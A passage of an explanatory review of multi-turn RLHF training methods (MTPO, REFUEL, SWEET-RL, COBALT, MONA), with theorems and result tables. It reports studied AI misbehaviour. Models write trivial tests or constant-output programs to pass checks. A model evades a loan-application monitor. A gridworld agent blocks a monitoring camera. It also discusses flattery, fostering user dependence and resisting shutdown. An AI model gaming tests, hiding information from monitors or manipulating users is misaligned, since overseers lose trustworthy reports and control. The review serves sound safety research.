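5. Deploy the new assistant and start again.

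If a customer buys after the assistant's third answer and γ is 0.9, the three answers get the labels 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the customer leaves without buying, all three get 0. The model in step 3 learns from these labels much as a reward model learns from numerical ratings. No user has to reply during step 4, because the model already estimates what the rest of the conversation is worth.

There is an obvious worry about this. The labels reflect how the old assistant carried on after each answer, but after training the new assistant will carry on. The paper's main theorem deals with it. Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, and Q^π the Q-values under the old one. If in every state s

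average of Q^π(s, a) over the answers of π′ ≥ average of Q^π(s, a) over the answers of π

then π′ does at least as well as π over the whole conversation, from any starting point.

One way to see why is to switch policies one turn at a time. Using π′ for the first answer and π for the rest can't be worse than using π throughout, because that is what the condition states. Using π′ for the second answer as well can't make things worse either, for the same reason, and so on to the end. The formal proof uses the identity

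V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1 / (1 − γ) × average of A^π(s, a)

where V is the value of the starting state s₀ and the average is over the states that π′ reaches, weighted towards earlier turns, and the answers it gives there. The condition makes the average advantage zero or more in each state, so the difference can't be negative.

In practice the condition holds only approximately. GRPO improves an average over sampled states, so results can get worse in some states even as the average improves, and the Q-values are estimates. A second theorem allows for such errors. If the estimates are off by at most ε and everything else works perfectly, the guarantee weakens by up to 2ε / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 could weaken it by as much as 0.2, which is large given that the rewards in the experiments were mostly between 0.2 and 1. This is a worst case, but small errors can add up over a conversation.

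Each round starts from a fresh log, so the assistant also trains on situations its own answers bring about, which isn't possible with the fixed prompts of ordinary RLHF.

A version of the paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, reports tests in simulated conversations modelled on sales. The revised version uses six simulated negotiations, including one in which the assistant sells items from Craigslist. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, played both sides, but only one side was trained. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations, with a reward only at the end of each conversation. The most informative comparison is with a baseline that used the same procedure but set γ to 0, so that only the answer that closed the deal got a positive label. The scores below are average discounted rewards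 on new scenarios, over three training runs.

| Negotiation | Before training | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five issues | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

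The short-sighted baseline improved on the untrained model in every negotiation. Its training favored closing deals quickly, and the discounted score partly measures how quickly deals close. On Craigslist it did about as well as the full method, whose trained seller needed only about one round of negotiation, down from more than two, which left few later turns to count. Counting later turns helped most clearly in three of the negotiations over several items or issues, though the gap for the job offer was small compared with the variation between runs. An exception was the negotiation over camping supplies, where the best method, at 0.54, treated every answer as good if the conversation ended in agreement and as bad if it didn't.

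The trained negotiators learned some recognisable tactics. When dividing books, hats and balls, they revealed how much they valued the items in 57% of conversations, down from 71%, and used what the other side had revealed in 91%, up from 83%. In the project negotiation, they more often asked about the other side's priorities and then proposed a complete package. Asking such a question brings no immediate reward, so its label would be 0 at γ = 0.

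Improvement was less steady than the theorem might suggest. The table uses the best round of each run, chosen by the scores during training. In the project negotiation, the full method had fallen to 0.51 by the last round, below the baseline's 0.55. No simulated user took part in the training step, but a language model played the other side in all the logged conversations. The experiments therefore show that the method can learn from logs, but not how well it would learn from those of real customers, who are more varied.

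Logs also contain little information about answers the assistant never gives. If the assistant has never asked a clarifying question, the model in step 3 has to extrapolate to estimate the value of asking one, and GRPO may then exploit errors in that estimate. The paper suggests prompting the assistant to vary its style during data collection. The returns would then come from a different policy than the one being trained, and correcting for that makes the method more complicated.

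### When a mistake costs at most one turn

Training on whole conversations would be unnecessary if an answer had little effect on what the assistant could achieve later. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programming tasks in which a model writes a program, receives the result of a failed test and tries again. The reward for each attempt is the share of hidden tests that the program passes.

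They rely on a property called one-step recoverability, which they take from earlier work by Jain and colleagues. A task has this property if the optimal advantage of every action in every state satisfies

−1 ≤ A*(s, a) ≤ 0

The upper limit is true of any task. The lower one means that no mistake costs more than the largest reward a single turn can bring. For programming the argument goes further. A bad program doesn't stop the model from writing a perfect one at the next attempt, so the future is worth the same either way, and

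A*(s, a) = R(s, a) − (highest reward available in s)

The best action is then the one with the highest immediate reward R, and greedy training loses nothing.

The argument depends more on this equation than on the definition of one-step recoverability. The Georgia example satisfies the definition, since answering at once has an advantage of only −0.08, yet training on the immediate reward would still lead the model to choose the wrong answer. The job negotiation also satisfies it, because the total reward can't exceed 1 and so no mistake can lower the reward by more than 1, but the baseline with γ = 0 still scored lower. One-step recoverability limits the damage from a short-sighted choice, but guaranteeing the right choice requires the value of the future to be the same whatever the model does now. Even in programming this is an idealisation, because different wrong programs fail different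 tests, and some failures are more informative than others.

A reference model first attempted each problem 16 times, with up to three programs per attempt. Chen and colleagues kept attempts that contained at least one correct program, dropped those that were too easy, and cut the rest into partial attempts, which gave about 13,000 for each of two models. The model in training received a partial attempt, including the earlier programs and test results, and wrote only the next program. It was trained with GRPO, and its reward depended on the hidden tests that program passed.

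The partial attempts come from the reference model, so the situations in training differ from those the new model would bring about itself. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a model that stays close to the reference, the resulting loss is at most proportional to T√η, where T is the number of turns and η is the permitted drift. Doubling the number of turns doubles this limit, as does quadrupling the permitted drift. The loss is limited because a model that stays close to the reference can't do much to change which situations arise. The proof doesn't assume recoverability, so it also applies to conversations. But the limit is of little use for long conversations or large changes in behaviour, where it can exceed the entire reward.

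The results for programming were good. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the last of nine attempts by two eight-billion-parameter models on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

| Model | Before training | After training on first attempts only | After training on partial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 22.7 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3 | 32.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 |

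Both models kept improving over more attempts than they had seen in training. Qwen3 solved 34.9% at its fourth attempt, compared with published results of 30.5% and 33.1% for two methods that train on whole sequences of attempts. Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison, because the training data and settings differed. Their method took an estimated 17 seconds per training example on four processors, compared with 27 seconds on eight for one of the others, not counting the time to collect the attempts.

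They also checked whether the method works only on problems where recovery is easy, by grouping problems by the share of the reference model's attempts that contained a correct program. The method helped in every group, but much less when the reference model rarely found a solution. The success rate rose from 2.1% to 7.9% where fewer than a quarter of attempts contained a correct program, and from 30.1% to 57.4% where between a quarter and a half did.

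The training also made Qwen3 more likely to spoil a correct program to satisfy a faulty test. When Chen and colleagues corrupted some of the tests so that correct programs appeared to fail, Qwen3 did this 229 times before training and 855 times after. Including corrupted test results in the training examples reduced the number to 85 but slightly worsened results on LiveCodeBench. An assistant faces a similar problem when a user wrongly corrects a right answer. Since the correction is already in the prompt when the assistant responds, one-step training can address this problem without counting later turns.

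Some conversations come close to meeting the condition. If an assistant gets a date wrong and the user points it out, the next answer can be as good as if the mistake had never happened. Many other conversations don't meet it, because the user may not notice the mistake or may act on it before coming back. An answer can also end the conversation. Suppose the assistant could give ten good answers with a reward of 0.8 each, but instead its first answer gets 0.8 and makes the user leave. The advantage of that answer is 0.8 − 8 = −7.2, far below −1, even though its immediate reward is as high as a good answer's. If an agent sends an email or deletes a file, it may be unable to undo the action later.

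### Who supplies the foresight

Outside tasks like programming, someone or something has to predict a response's later effects and include them in the score. Raters can do this if they foresee what the user will say, what the assistant will do next and how much that will matter to the user. Some researchers consider relying on human foresight a safeguard, because the assistant then gets credit only for effects that a person expected and approved of.

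Raters may not do this unprompted, but instruction could help. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to move people towards a chosen preference model by showing them the quantities behind it, training them, and changing the question they answered. When people had been trained to judge by regret, even an algorithm that assumed partial return could learn reward functions that led to good behaviour. The paper's explanation, which Knox and colleagues proved, is that the algorithm had learned an optimal advantage. Developers of chat assistants could train raters or reword their instructions, but they couldn't show raters the regret of an answer, because nobody knows it.

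The alternative is to learn the score from whole conversations, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* does. Raters then don't have to guess how an answer will affect later turns. Each training episode still ends after one answer, but the reward credits that answer for what happened in later turns, so this is in substance whole-conversation training. A sales assistant trained this way can learn to say something because it tends to lead to a purchase three turns later, even though the training algorithm handles only one answer at a time.

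## The view that assistants should be trained on whole conversations

Some researchers prefer to train on whole conversations rather than score a single answer by how it might affect later turns. In their methods, a real or simulated user replies during training, and the assistant learns from how the whole conversation turns out. Two papers from 2024 provided the basis for later methods, which have built on them or replaced parts of them.

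### What single answers miss

An answer can look worse by itself but lead to a better result later in the conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by researchers at Google, gives the example of a seller who asks too high a price as part of a strategy that can end in a better sale. Suppose buyers always settle halfway between the opening price and $8,000. Opening at $10,000 then brings $9,000, and opening at $12,000 brings $10,000. Even if the higher price drives away one buyer in twenty, it earns $9,500 on average. A rater who reads only the opening message can't tell that the higher price earns more, because that depends on how buyers respond.

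A series of good answers also doesn't necessarily make a good conversation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes sample conversations in which models trained with one-step methods tend to start from scratch at every turn and repeat earlier calculations. Each answer might satisfy a rater who saw it alone, but a user who has read the previous ones has to search for the new part.

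Other messages are valuable only in combination. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave models an incomplete description of a Python function to write. GPT-4o passed all the hidden tests in 16% of tasks when it had to write the code at once, and in 40% when it could first question a simulated colleague, even though the questions contained no code that could pass a test.

The last argument is that the conversation histories in the training data may differ from those the new model produces. Suppose an older model always asked for the user's city before recommending restaurants. In its logged conversations, the user's second message always includes a city, and a new model trained on those turns learns to recommend restaurants in a known city. If the new model doesn't ask for the city in its own first answer, it reaches the second turn without one, a situation absent from its training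 data. Its error on the logs can be close to zero while its own conversations go badly. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and it gets worse as conversations get longer. If each answer has a 5% chance of leading to a situation absent from the training data, about 40% of ten-turn conversations will reach one.

The remedy is to let the current model write its own side of the training conversations, so that it gets practice with the results of its own mistakes. Some evidence from agents suggests that this practice matters. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from such training mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than to consistently better single steps. The advantage can shrink or reverse when the agent is allowed fewer interactions.

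But covariate shift is a separate problem from credit assignment. A developer could generate fresh histories with the current model and still reward only the next answer. Covariate shift is therefore a reason to train in live conversations, but it doesn't show that later turns should count toward the reward.

### Preferences between two finished conversations

The Google team's method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), trains an assistant on comparisons between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt, without judgments of the individual answers.

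MTPO also drops the assumption that every conversation has a score. Scores would require that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C, but the combined preferences of many people can be circular, and then no set of scores fits them. MTPO therefore looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two copies of the assistant each try to produce the preferred conversation. If three styles of conversation beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses each style a third of the time.

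To give credit to single answers, the method redefines the Q-value. The new Q-value is the chance that a conversation continuing from this answer will be preferred to one that the current assistant conducts from the beginning, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each round then updates the policy by

new π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(αη) × π(y | x)^(1 − αη) × e^(ηQ(x, y))

Here x is the conversation so far, y is an answer, π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting one. The step size is η, and α sets how strongly the update pulls back towards π₀. If one answer leads to the preferred conversation 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, then with α close to 0 and η equal to 1, the odds of the better answer rise by about 11%.

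The team proves that the policy approaches the equilibrium π\* of the game with the drift penalty included. After t rounds,

KL(π\* ‖ π_t) ≤ 32HB² / [α²(t + 1)]

KL measures how much two policies' conversations differ and is 0 if they are the same. H is the number of turns, and B is a limit on the size of the Q-values. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The result applies to the latest policy, whereas many results about games apply only to an average of all the policies so far.

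The proof assumes exact Q-values, and it doesn't usefully estimate how fast the method converges at the settings in the experiments. With α at 0.005, ten turns and B at 1, the bound on the distance is still about 256 after 50,000 rounds. Another result in the paper limits that distance to at most 1/(2α), or 100, before training starts. The theorem establishes that the method has the right target, but experiments have to show whether it is worth using.

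The main experiment, Education Dialogue, simulates school lessons. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example lessons in which the student prefers a way of learning, such as discussions or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know this beforehand. Two small T5 language models learned from these examples to play the teacher and the student. Gemini then compared pairs of finished lessons, with instructions to favor clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who feel free to ask questions and disagree. The instructions described these qualities as "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". The teacher was trained to give engaging lessons, which may not be the lessons students learn most from.

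The team compared MTPO with two kinds of one-step training. In one, Gemini saw the lesson so far and two possible teacher replies, and predicted which would lead to a better lesson. In the other, the lesson continued from both replies to the end before Gemini chose. The team also tried ordinary RLHF with a reward model for finished conversations, and a variant, MTPO-τ, that mixes in some of the starting model's behaviour when it generates conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each whole-conversation method won, as judged by a smaller language model.

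| Opponent | RLHF on whole conversations | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79 | 91 | 91 |
| One-step RLHF, judge predicts the effect | 60 | 61 | 65 |
| One-step RLHF, judge sees how both lessons end | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| RLHF on whole conversations | – | 57 | 59 |

One-step training did no better when the judge saw how both lessons ended than when it had to guess the endings. This is evidence against only one version of the idea that a far-sighted score is enough. The researchers suggest that an estimate of an answer's later value becomes biased as the policy changes during training. Rémi Munos, one of the researchers, later co-wrote *Iterative Policy Optimization*, whose method makes a new estimate after each deployment.

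Gemini judged MTPO-τ better than one-step RLHF in 72% of comparisons for models with 770 million parameters, and in more than 90% for models with three billion. Gemini had also supplied the training preferences, so the result shows that the larger model learned Gemini's preferences about lessons better from whole conversations. The researchers accept that this was the real goal of the set-up. They call the work a proof of concept and list the small models and simulated environments as limitations.

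In another experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. MTPO learned from comparisons alone and reached an average reward of 58.6, about the same as reinforcement learning that used the price directly (58.4). RLHF on whole conversations reached 53.2. This suggests that comparisons contain enough information to learn from. None of the methods was one-step, so the experiment doesn't test whether one-step training would miss the benefit of a high opening price.

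### Two continuations of one conversation

*Regressing the Relative Future* introduces REFUEL, which extends REBEL from single answers to conversations. REFUEL compares two conversations that are identical up to a certain turn, so a difference in how they end is easier to trace to the answer given at that turn.

Each training example begins with an opening prompt, a random length of one to five turns, and a random turn within that length. The current model talks with a simulated user until the conversation reaches its full length. The program then goes back to the chosen turn, has the model write another answer, and plays out the rest again. For a language model, going back only means supplying the earlier part of the conversation as the prompt. A reward model scores both complete conversations, and training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

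{ (1/η) × [ln (π(y | s) / π_t(y | s)) − ln (π(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s))] − (R − R′) }²

Here s is the shared history, y and y′ are the two answers, and R and R′ are the scores of the conversations that followed. π_t is the current policy and π is the new one. The loss is zero if the change in the log-odds of the two answers, divided by η, equals the difference between the scores.

The difference in score between a single pair of conversations is noisy, but the noise averages out over many pairs. In the Georgia example, with total reward as the score, asking always scores 1.4, while answering at once scores 1.6 after a right guess and 0.9 after a wrong one. Asking therefore scores 0.2 less in 60% of pairs and 0.5 more in the other 40%. On average it scores 0.08 more, which equals the gap between the two Q-values. At η = 1, training would aim to raise the odds of asking by about 8%. Fitting by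 least squares gives this average directly, so no critic has to predict the Q-values.

Gao and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies from T rounds of training falls short of a comparison policy π\* by no more than an amount proportional to

H√(1/T) + H√(C_s C_y ε)

The average squared error of the fit on the model's own conversations is ε. The coverage assumption is that C_s and C_y are both finite. C_s is the largest ratio of how often π\* reaches a given point in a conversation to how often the model in training does, and C_y is the same ratio for answers.

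Suppose π\* asks a clarifying question half the time in some situation where the model asks one only once in a thousand times. C_y is then at least 500, which makes the second term about 22 times as large as it would be with C_y at 1. If the model never asks, the guarantee no longer applies. REFUEL can strengthen a behavior the model already shows occasionally, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will discover a new one. The experiments with a simulated user also ran for only two rounds, so the first term would not have been small.

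In those experiments, Llama-3.1-70B played the user and REFUEL trained Llama-3-8B. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. The simulated user was told to read the conversation, pretend to be the user, and answer "What question would you ask next?" It had no goal of its own and no way to end the conversation. Because it had to ask a question every time, it might never have properly answered a clarifying question from the assistant. The set-up is therefore much better suited to testing how well an assistant handles follow-up questions than whether it should ask questions itself.

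GPT-4 compared each model's conversations with those of the untrained Llama-3-8B on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won at each turn. The models in the first three rows were trained with REBEL and differ in where the earlier turns came from and whether later turns counted.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
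| Logged histories, last answer only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Own histories, last answer only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Logged histories, later turns count | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL (own histories, later turns count) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B without this training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

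Training on the model's own histories and counting later turns each added about 2.7 points to the average, and doing both added about 5. Standard one-step training was the best of the four methods on the first turn and the worst on the last two. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B began with a big lead, but REFUEL overtook it on the fourth turn. Llama-3.1-70B still had the higher average.

These differences are small for a test of 500 prompts, where a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The logged data also contained few long conversations. About 54% had one turn and 3% had five, whereas REFUEL's own conversations were spread evenly over all five lengths. Some of its advantage in later turns may therefore come from more training on them. The comparison with the second row doesn't have this problem because that method's conversations were also spread evenly, and REFUEL beat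 it by 2.4 points on average.

Gao and colleagues also ran a test in which the user's questions came from recorded conversations and stayed the same whatever the assistant said. On UltraInteract, REFUEL beat the untrained model in 79.6% of comparisons, and training on the last answer with the model's own histories beat it in 73.4%. The method that counted later turns from logged histories won only 34.4%, so it made the model worse. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the three methods were much closer, at 82.8%, 80.2% and 78.6% respectively.

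No one has directly compared REFUEL with MTPO. Gao and colleagues left out PPO-based methods because the critic takes too much memory.

### Later methods

MTPO receives no judgement until the conversation is over. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) kept the game between two copies of the assistant but had a judge compare them at every turn, so the model could learn which turns went wrong. Their faster algorithm, OMPO, needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε to get within ε of the equilibrium. By their account, earlier methods, including MTPO, need a number proportional to 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore takes twice as many updates with OMPO and four times as many with the earlier methods.

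On a benchmark that scores conversations from 1 to 10, OMPO raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model from 6.22 to 6.78. The best result from a method that compared only whole conversations was 6.58. But to save computation, Wu and colleagues scored each answer in this experiment only by the comparison at its own turn, although the theory counts all later turns. The method as tested was therefore close to one-step training on the model's own histories.

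*SWEET-RL* still judges whole conversations but learns how much credit to give each answer. It trains a critic on pairs of conversations, using the same kind of formula as the regret model of Knox and colleagues, so that answers tend to get higher advantages in the conversation with the higher final reward, for example the one whose code passes the tests. The critic is given the reference solution, which the assistant never sees, so it can recognise when a question was about exactly the detail the assistant was missing. The assistant then trains on one answer at a time, with the critic's advantages in place of a reward model.

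With this method, a Llama model with eight billion parameters solved 40.4% of the programming tasks, the same as GPT-4o. It had solved 22.4% before training, and 34.4% with a method that compared whole conversations without dividing the credit. When the critic had no access to the reference solution, the result fell to 31.2%. Just over half of the gain therefore depended on information that a developer has for programming exercises but usually lacks for ordinary chat, such as a conversation about whether to change jobs.

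More recent methods often use GRPO on groups of complete conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a user simulator, then freezes it and has the assistant hold several conversations with it for each task. Its training algorithm comes from *UserRL* (2025), which tried different ways of assigning rewards to turns. One gives every turn the same reward, and another adds the discounted rewards of later turns to each turn's own. *MIMESIS* also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into notes on individual answers. The assistant learns from these notes during training but doesn't see them when deployed.

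*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) gives each answer in a conversation its own credit, much as REFUEL does, by going back to each turn and simulating the conversation forward from there. With the same total number of simulated turns, this worked better than scoring complete conversations. Branching from a shared history is therefore still in use, even where GRPO has replaced REFUEL's loss.

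*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to play every participant, each with its own goals, instead of a separate user simulator. GPT-5 scores each participant at the end. Spreading that one reward over thousands of tokens makes training unstable, so the method first calculates an advantage for each turn and then divides it among that turn's tokens. In simulated social situations, the trained model scored higher than one trained on rewards for single utterances. However, GPT-5 models provided both the training reward and the final evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect what those models tend to rate highly. The model also improved at persuasion, which is less welcome in an assistant that people rely on for advice than in a negotiation.

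### The cost of playing conversations out

The most obvious objection to training on whole conversations is the cost of running a simulated user. Developers can avoid that cost by training on logged conversations instead, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* and *SWEET-RL* do.

REFUEL keeps the number of simulated turns low by branching only once per conversation. Because the conversation length and the branching turn are random, a training example takes an average of five assistant answers and three simulated user messages. A one-step comparison on a logged prompt takes two answers and no simulated user messages. REFUEL needs two and a half times as many answers, plus messages from a user model almost nine times the size of the assistant. This extra computation is substantial, but far less than branching at every turn would require.

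Training REFUEL with a simulated user also took modest computing time, at two hours for each of its two rounds on eight H100 processors. The experiments with recorded questions had no simulated user and trained only the last four layers of the model, but they took two days on one dataset and four on the other with the same number of processors. One likely reason is that they generated new conversations for every batch of 32 examples, while the simulated-user experiment generated a whole dataset at once. Keeping the histories up to date can thus take longer than simulating the user. MTPO was slower still for its size. At the reported speed of one step every ten seconds, its 50,000 steps would take about six days on 16 of Google's AI processors, for models with at most three billion parameters.

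None of these figures includes the work of making the simulated user realistic. If the simulated user never gets impatient, misunderstands an answer or acts on bad advice, the assistant learns nothing about those consequences, even with a faster computer.

### Who judges a whole conversation

Training on whole conversations also requires judging which conversations went well. People take longer to do this than to compare single answers, and in the experiments language models or automatic tests did nearly all the judging.

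Automatic tests work well when the conversation is supposed to produce something. In *SWEET-RL*, a function counted as correct if it passed ten hidden tests, however the conversation had gone. Language models are more flexible as judges but easier to mislead. When Zhou and colleagues had a Llama model compare possible messages at each turn, the messages' length and format easily swayed its choices, even when it had the reference solution. Jiang and colleagues ran into reward hacking when rewards were given at the end of a conversation, and propose filtering out individual poor-quality turns. This brings back some judgement of single answers, as a check on the judgement of the whole conversation.

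Another option is to have the simulated user rate the assistant's replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares ratings from a separate judge model with ratings that the simulated user gives along with its replies. In both cases the assistant learns to raise the average rating over all turns. A simulated user's rating may be closer to what a real user would feel, and it saves running another model. But training on these ratings rewards the assistant for influencing the user's later ratings, for example through flattery, as well as for giving better answers.

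## The view that one-step optimisation makes models safer

Some safety researchers see it as an advantage that one-step training leaves out later rewards, because a model then gains nothing in training by steering towards them. They accept that some good answers, such as clarifying questions, help only later. But they want training to reward those answers because an overseer expects them to help, not because of their observed results.

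### Approval instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an early version of this idea in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". A human overseer, Hugh, rates actions, and an AI agent, Arthur, takes the action it expects Hugh would rate highest after long thought. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays moves that win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. The approval-directed Arthur makes a move only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker player of the two limits how well Arthur plays.

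Christiano thought that an agent guided by its overseer's rating of each action would fail less severely than one pursuing a goal. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, and people will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because its designers would otherwise correct the goal.

The ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it is only a minor inconvenience, the detour has the higher expected rating.

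Rohin Shah, who later worked on a version of this idea at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the main benefit of one-step optimisation is that slightly wrong feedback is less likely to encourage disastrous behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a point for every berry it collects. A very capable agent could collect more berries by seizing resources and preventing people from switching it off. Most simple long-run rewards have this problem, so a small mistake in specifying one can encourage disastrous behaviour. A person rating single actions would disapprove if they saw the agent try to seize resources. Shah also gave a milder example, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person rating its steering would not have approved of.

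### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a training method in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning short-sighted training with far-sighted feedback. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where a model needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward in an unwanted way. In single-step reward hacking, one unwanted action scores highly by itself.

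Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest Q-value. MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces the value of the next state with an overseer's forecast, so it looks for the action a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

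In the Georgia example, if the overseer correctly forecasts the next turn's reward, these totals equal the Q-values at γ = 1, so asking has a higher total than answering. The forecasts don't have to be exact. Asking earns 0.2 less than answering in the present turn, so its total is higher as long as its forecast is more than 0.2 above the forecast for answering.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best policy. If it equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert from any state, so it can improve on imitation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* relies on the same kind of argument, but its method learns forecasts from what happened in logged conversations. MONA doesn't allow this, because the approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. The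 approval can come from human ratings, a reward model trained on them, or a hand-written rule. It can even come from a lengthy research project, since overseers don't have to rate actions while the agent is working.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

The central theorem of *MONA* uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something that the action is trained to increase. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths can be long:

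action → present state → next state → … → later state → later reward

Every state and reward on the path is therefore something the agent has a reason to influence. Under MONA there are only two short paths:

action → present state → immediate reward

action → present state → approval

The agent still receives rewards for its later actions, but the present action gets no credit for them. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards.

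Suppose an answer that makes a user more dependent on the assistant lowers the reward by 0.1 in the present turn and raises it by 0.3 in each of the next five. Whole-conversation training at γ = 1 would credit the answer with a gain of 1.4. One-step training would credit it with a loss of 0.1 and make such answers rarer, unless the overseer approved of them. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the manipulation, provided they don't rate the manipulative answer above the alternatives.

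The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well. The theorem also doesn't rule out a model trained this way finding a multi-step hack by luck. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two paths. The rewards below produce the same totals as their example.

| | Rewards | Total after 1 step | Total after 2 steps | Total after 3 steps |
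|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, which happens to be the best, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends up with −91. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always bring more reward. A short horizon can also fail to prevent a hack if the hack's first step happens to score well. The team considers such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation, but could not prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of hacks.

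### Writing tests and then code

In one of their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for a problem, then a program that had to pass them. A frozen copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because the model was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it, they told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution.

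Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the program earned later. The grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Ordinary training therefore favoured easier tests if they lost half of their grade (0.05) but let the program pass one more test in ten (0.1). MONA trained the test-writing step on the grade alone, so a higher program score could not make up for a worse grade.

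Both methods improved the model's programs at first. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program for the same problem used Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model settled on programs that always returned the same value.

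Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the model had not written. A developer who looked only at the training reward would therefore have chosen the model that wrote worse programs.

A trivial test can still be correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA's model didn't write trivial tests too. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, about this. Lindner thought the model didn't tend to write trivial tests to begin with, and that the grader also favoured more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not try a grader that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment is good evidence that credit for the later reward pushed the model towards easy tests,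 but removing that credit may not be enough if the grader scores easy tests as highly as good ones.

MONA also left the model able to hack the tests in a single step, by writing a program that just listed the expected output for each one. Lindner said this sometimes happened, though more often under ordinary training, and that the penalty for long programs helped to prevent it.

In another two-step task, a model summarized loan applications and then decided whether to approve them. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to get information past a monitor undetected.

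### Blocking the camera

Two steps are very few, so the team also used a small game with up to 50 steps. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole, which a camera monitors. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want the agent to push in one box, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. The intended solution would earn 0.90 points if it took 10 steps, and this hack would earn 1.75 if it took 25.

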